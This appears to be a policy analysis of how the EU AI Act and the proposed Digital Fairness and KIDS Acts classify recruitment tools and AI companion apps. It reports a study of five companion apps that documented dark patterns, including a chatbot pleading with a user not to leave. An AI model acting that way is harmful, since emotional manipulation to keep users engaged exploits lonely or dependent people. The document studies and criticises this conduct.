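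In November 2021, a draft from the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, excluded general-purpose systems unless somebody gave them a purpose that the law covered. The Council's agreed position of December 2022 would instead have applied adapted high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that customers might put to a high-risk use, unless the provider excluded all such uses in good faith. The European Parliament's text of June 2023 put duties directly on the developers of foundation models, whatever the models were for. The political deal of December 2023 kept that approach and added the compute threshold, so that the heaviest duties would apply only to the largest models.

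### How the Act sorts a product

The final Act has six sets of rules, and one product can fall under several of them.

| Rules | What decides coverage | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | The technique and the harm it causes | 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | Intended purpose | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Intended purpose, through product law | 2 August 2028 |
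| Disclosure | Whether the system talks to people or generates content | 2 August 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Generality | 2 August 2025 |
| Models with systemic risk | Training compute above 10^25 operations, or a Commission decision | 2 August 2025 |

Article 5 lists the **prohibited practices**. One ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It applies if the technique appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Another covers systems that harmfully exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. A provider can't avoid either ban by relabelling the product.

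Annex III lists high-risk purposes in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it. A system with a listed purpose is exempt if it only performs a narrow procedural task or another similarly minor one, but never if it profiles people.

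An AI system is also high-risk if it is a **regulated product** that needs third-party assessment, or a safety component of one. Under Rule 11 of the EU's medical device regulation, most software for diagnosis or treatment needs such an assessment, so a chatbot whose maker offers it as a treatment for depression would normally be high-risk. The same chatbot sold for wellness normally would not be, so the AI Act shares this weakness of device law.

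The disclosure rules in Article 50 require providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form.

The rules for **general-purpose models** cover a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of tasks. Under the rough test in the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. The developer must document the model, give the companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

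The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is capable enough to pose **systemic risk**. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as benchmark results and the number of users. SB 53 gives no Californian official a comparable power.

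The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, set the start dates for high-risk systems. The Council announced the package's formal adoption on 29 June 2026, according to AIG (2026), a newsletter on EU policy. Without the amendments, the duties for Annex III uses would have started in August 2026 and those for regulated products a year later.

One practical reason for delay was that companies lacked technical standards explaining how to comply. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reported in April that only one of the main draft standards had completed public consultation. The Omnibus gave older products a shorter extension on disclosure. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) notes that systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to meet the updated Article 50.

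### One model as a recruiter and a companion

A developer that trains a general model with 4 × 10^25 operations has the systemic-risk duties whatever its customers do. Another firm might license that model, fine-tune it on old job applications, write a system prompt and sell employers a tool that ranks candidates. That tool is high-risk because Annex III lists systems intended to analyse and filter job applications. The exemption for minor tasks does not apply, because scoring a candidate's record is profiling.

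Nannini and colleagues describe a product like this as two regulated objects. The developer is responsible for the model, and the firm is responsible for the system it has built on the model.

Article 25 deals with people who take over a system that already exists. A distributor, an importer, a deployer (an organisation that uses the system in its work) or any other third party becomes the provider if it does one of three things:

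- puts its own name on a high-risk system
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of a system in a way that makes it high-risk.

An employer that sets up a general assistant to rank every job applicant has probably changed the system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The employer then has the same obligations as a firm that sells specialised hiring software, including the duty to have technical documentation for a system it didn't build. The original provider is no longer responsible for that particular system, but it normally has to cooperate and give the employer the information and technical access it needs.

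Fine-tuning could in theory also make the firm the provider of a new general-purpose model. The July 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute, which here is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and the firm fine-tunes it on 50 million tokens, this takes about 3 × 10^19 operations, roughly 1/400,000 of the threshold.

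Sales are disappointing, so the firm turns the same model into a companion. It replaces the recruitment instructions with a persona who is fond of the user, fine-tunes the model on affectionate conversations, adds memory and charges a monthly subscription. In the table, the high-risk duties are assumed to have started.

| Duty | Recruitment screener | Companion |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks before and after sale | Yes | No |
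| Check training data for bias | Yes | No |
| Design the system for human oversight | Yes | No |
| Register it in an EU database | Yes | No |
| Tell people that AI is involved | Yes, and the employer must tell applicants | Yes, unless it is obvious |
| Avoid harmful manipulation | Yes | Yes |
| Developer's duties for the model | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Article 25 does not affect the second conversion, because it applies to a change of purpose only if the new purpose makes the system high-risk. The firm is still the companion's provider, but it has few duties in that role.

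One reason for the difference is that Annex III mostly lists situations in which an institution uses AI to decide something about a person. A job applicant can't opt out of an employer's ranking software the way a user can delete a companion they dislike. This argument is weakest for users who have become dependent on their companion, who most need protection.

### Can a provider exclude high-risk uses in its terms?

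The provider of a general assistant can help itself a lot by forbidding customers to use it for recruitment, because the Act infers intended purpose from the information the provider supplies. The FDA can also consider a product's design and the circumstances of its sale. A company that knows recruiters are pasting CVs into its assistant therefore seems safer under the European definition, which doesn't mention customers' actual use.

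Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends on the provider's sales material as well as its terms of use. A clause banning use in hiring therefore carries little weight if the company's website shows recruiters how to rank applicants with the system.

Under Article 25, a provider that has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one doesn't have to give documentation to someone who does so anyway. An employer that ignores or never reads the ban can therefore end up with all the duties of a provider and none of the documents it needs to fulfil them. This may deter careful employers, but others will probably not realise that they have become providers.

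The Council's 2022 draft was stricter with providers. Under that draft, an exclusion would not have counted if the provider had sufficient reason to think people might misuse the system. Negotiators dropped this rule along with the rest of the Council's approach to general-purpose systems.

The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on high-risk classification, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reported later that month that the Commission had missed the deadline and that this deepened the uncertainty. Two earlier sets of guidelines take different approaches to exclusions for other parts of the Act.

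Under the February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, providers of general-purpose systems should forbid prohibited uses in their terms and build in safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse. The July 2025 guidelines on models give more weight to the developer's wording. If a developer clearly excludes the EU market, a company that still builds the model into a product for that market takes over the developer's role.

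The approach in the February guidelines would work better for recruitment than a sentence in the provider's terms, which takes almost no effort to add and may not change what customers do. A provider can train its assistant to decline to rank applicants, and a regulator can test how often it does so. But the guidelines apply this approach to banned practices. Recruitment software is legal, so extending the approach to it would mean asking providers to block a use that the Act permits under conditions.

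### Where companion apps fit

Annex III doesn't mention companionship. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service in May, found that the EU had no specific legal framework for AI companions, although the AI Act and the laws on data protection and online platforms may apply to them.

Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) write in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* that it is uncertain how the AI Act classifies companions, and they consider two readings. A companion might be high-risk as a biometric system intended for emotion recognition, which Annex III lists, or it might count as a general-purpose model, with fewer duties. They doubt the first reading because the context suggests that legislators were worried about categorising people remotely by their faces or other biometric data.

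Most companions probably fall outside the Act's definition of emotion recognition. The definition covers systems that infer emotions from biometric data, and the Commission's February 2025 guidelines do not count the content of written text as biometric. A companion that reads "I feel awful" and responds with sympathy therefore falls outside the definition. If the provider adds voice calls and intends the system to detect sadness in the user's tone, it would probably be covered. This is odd, because a text companion can encourage just as much dependence as one with a voice.

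Treating a companion chatbot as a general-purpose model is of limited help, because the resulting duties fall on the developer of the model inside the app and mostly concern documentation and copyright.

The ban on harmful manipulation is therefore the strongest rule that currently applies to companion chatbots. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, describes the ban as promising but limited in practice. The report attributes the limits to uncertainty over what counts as a manipulative practice and to the requirement of "significant harm", which often excludes psychological harm.

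The Commission's guidelines are more favourable to users on harm. They accept that psychological harm can be significant, and include the example of a companionship app that uses emotional cues to make users attached in an addiction-like way. A regulator would still have to connect a particular technique to a decision the user would not otherwise have made, and then to the harm. That is very hard to do for one message, but it may be possible for a pattern that an operator repeats across thousands of users, if the regulator can get the chat records.

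### An evaluation of five companion apps

Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in *Playing Games with My Heart*. From a list of over 130 companion apps, they chose the five with the most users that focus on simulated relationships and let users customise the characters. In November 2025 one researcher followed a script in each app, first while signing up, then before paying, and then with a subscription. The researcher also reopened each app after breaks of 4 and 25 hours. For the second and third stages, two people independently annotated the recordings of each app, then compared notes.

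They made 575 annotations. Many marked *dark patterns*, which the researchers define as interface designs that benefit the designer at the user's expense, whatever the designer intended.

| App | Dark patterns in information or choices | Human-like presentation | Stereotypes and erotica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 50 | 51 | 2 |
| Nomi | 37 | 25 | 4 |
| HiWaifu | 35 | 19 | 3 |
| Linky | 34 | 18 | 33 |
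| Paradot | 31 | 58 | 13 |

They recorded another 89 dark patterns that did not fit the categories in the table, and 65 technical faults.

Many of the patterns concerned money. A typical subscription screen had a large button to subscribe and a tiny "X" to decline. All five apps sold their own virtual currency, and Linky had a gambling game in which users spent it on random cards. Paradot charged more for white skin tones than for others.

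Other patterns used the user's relationship with the character. Replika, Linky and Paradot assigned that relationship a level, which rose with certain actions and could unlock more "intimacy". When the researcher said they planned to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply".

The study is also relevant to the dispute over what an operator has *designed*, which matters under New York's 2025 law. Of 171 cases of human-like presentation, the researchers found 67 in the interface and 84 in text or images from the model. They could not separate the two in the other 20. An operator can plausibly deny planning a particular sentence, but not a feature like Replika's diary, which reports what the character supposedly did while the user was away.

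The evidence shows that these features exist and that new users quickly meet them without looking for them. It doesn't measure harm, since nobody in the study became attached to an app. The counts also depend on judgement, and the annotators disagreed over about 12% of the patterns in the open category, often because they could not say when ordinary marketing becomes manipulation. The study covers apps built for companionship, so regulators can't use it to tell how a general assistant would score.

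Rauh and colleagues want the EU to classify AI services with "significant relationship-forming potential" as high-risk. They suggest updating Annex III under the criteria in Article 7. They also want safety assessments before sale and a duty to report incidents afterwards.

The Commission couldn't carry out this proposal on its own, because Article 7 lets it add new uses to Annex III only within the eight existing areas, and companionship doesn't belong to any of them. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to add a ninth area. They would then face the problem that California faced with "social needs", since a general assistant with memory can also form relationships.

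Some high-risk duties would also suit companion apps better than others. Risk management and testing would be useful because operators would have to consider what happens when a lonely user tries to leave. Human oversight makes sense for a hiring tool, since a recruiter can overrule a bad ranking, but in a companion app it could mean that staff read intimate conversations, which few users would consider protection.

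The researchers also argue that the models in these apps might pose systemic risk, given known cases of serious harm. This argument is weak for a small model, because the Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. A companion can do great harm to one person without them.

### The Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act

Two new proposals would regulate companion apps without classifying them as high-risk. The Commission published the Digital Fairness Act, a reform of consumer law, on 11 November 2026. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would prohibit all traders from using deceptive or manipulative online interfaces. A similar ban in the Digital Services Act applies only to online platforms.

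Several provisions match the findings on companion apps closely:

- The ban on manipulative interfaces could cover the unequal subscription buttons, and perhaps the relationship levels.
- Traders would have to show the real-money value of anything priced in a paid virtual currency. If minors use the product, the currency would be off by default for them.
- Traders could not target advertisements by profiling people with sensitive data, such as data on health or sexual orientation, which users often reveal to a companion.

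It is less clear whether Nomi's plea not to leave would count as part of an interface, because the model generated it, unlike the buttons, which people designed. A regulator could answer that the chat is the interface of a companion app, and that the trader is responsible for how the interface operates as well as for its design.

According to the blog, the Commission's preferred option had included a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerability, but the proposal's article on advertising omits it. An operator could therefore still target a lonely adult with advertising in some cases, if it avoided the sensitive categories of data. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) left open whether the proposal would protect consumers well in relation to AI agents.

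The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, addresses companionship directly. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes the Act's Article 14, which covers "AI companions" and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can access. Providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, a chatbot could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Providers would also have to assess risks before release and, unless they are small companies, keep monitoring them afterwards.

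The duties are the same for both categories, so the distinction has little legal significance, as Roeingh observes, and an operator gains nothing by insisting that its product is a general assistant. This avoids most of the arguments about classification that California's definition has caused. The duty itself is hard to meet, because a provider has to predict when comfort will turn into dependence, which may happen months later and differently for a child of 10 than for one of 17. Roeingh also points out that Article 14 doesn't expressly address training, where a model can learn to be agreeable.

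Some evidence supports the broad scope. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17. Among the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it. That figure is rough because the subgroup is small, but it is consistent with the British finding that teenagers confide in ordinary assistants.

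Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the proposal would mean chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Article 14, as Roeingh describes it, is narrower because it targets dependence without banning companionship. Parliament and the Council must still agree to both proposals. The Digital Fairness Act would not apply until twelve months after it enters into force.

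### Does the combination close the gaps?

In the recruitment case, each test fills a gap left by the other. If the law only listed purposes, the developer of the general model would have no duties until somebody declared a purpose, and the firm would have to assess a model it knew little about. The model rules require the developer to supply information about the model. With a compute test alone, no rule would require the firm to check whether its tool ranks women lower.

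Neither the Act's intended-purpose test nor its compute test covers a companion chatbot built on a small model. Its purpose isn't on the list of high-risk uses, and the model's training compute may be less than a tenth of the threshold. Both tests also leave out the relationship between the app and its user. The operator's main remaining duties are disclosure and avoiding harmful manipulation.

A general assistant may be better covered than a dedicated companion app. If its model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, the developer has to assess systemic risks, which the Act defines to include harm to public health that can spread at scale. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the model rules also lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. That category is aimed at manipulation of large populations and powerful decision-makers,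 so a chatbot talking one user out of leaving would not qualify. But ChatGPT has more than 100 million users in Europe, and the Commission could reasonably ask OpenAI whether the model encourages dependence among them, a question SB 53 gives regulators no similar basis to ask.

Undeclared use is another weakness of the Act. A manager who asks a general assistant to compare forty CVs gets much the same service as a customer of a CV-screening product, but nobody has assessed the assistant for that purpose. The Act may treat the employer as the provider, but a regulator is unlikely to find out unless a rejected applicant complains. A regulator can at least inspect an employer. When someone uses a general assistant as a companion at home, there is no similar organisation to inspect, and companionship is not a high-risk purpose under the Act.

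A ninth area in Annex III would close part of the gap, but separate duties like those in the KIDS Act seem the better choice. These duties cover the features that create dependence, regardless of the model's size or how the provider describes it. If legislators pass the act as proposed, the duties will protect users of both companion apps and general assistants until they turn 18.
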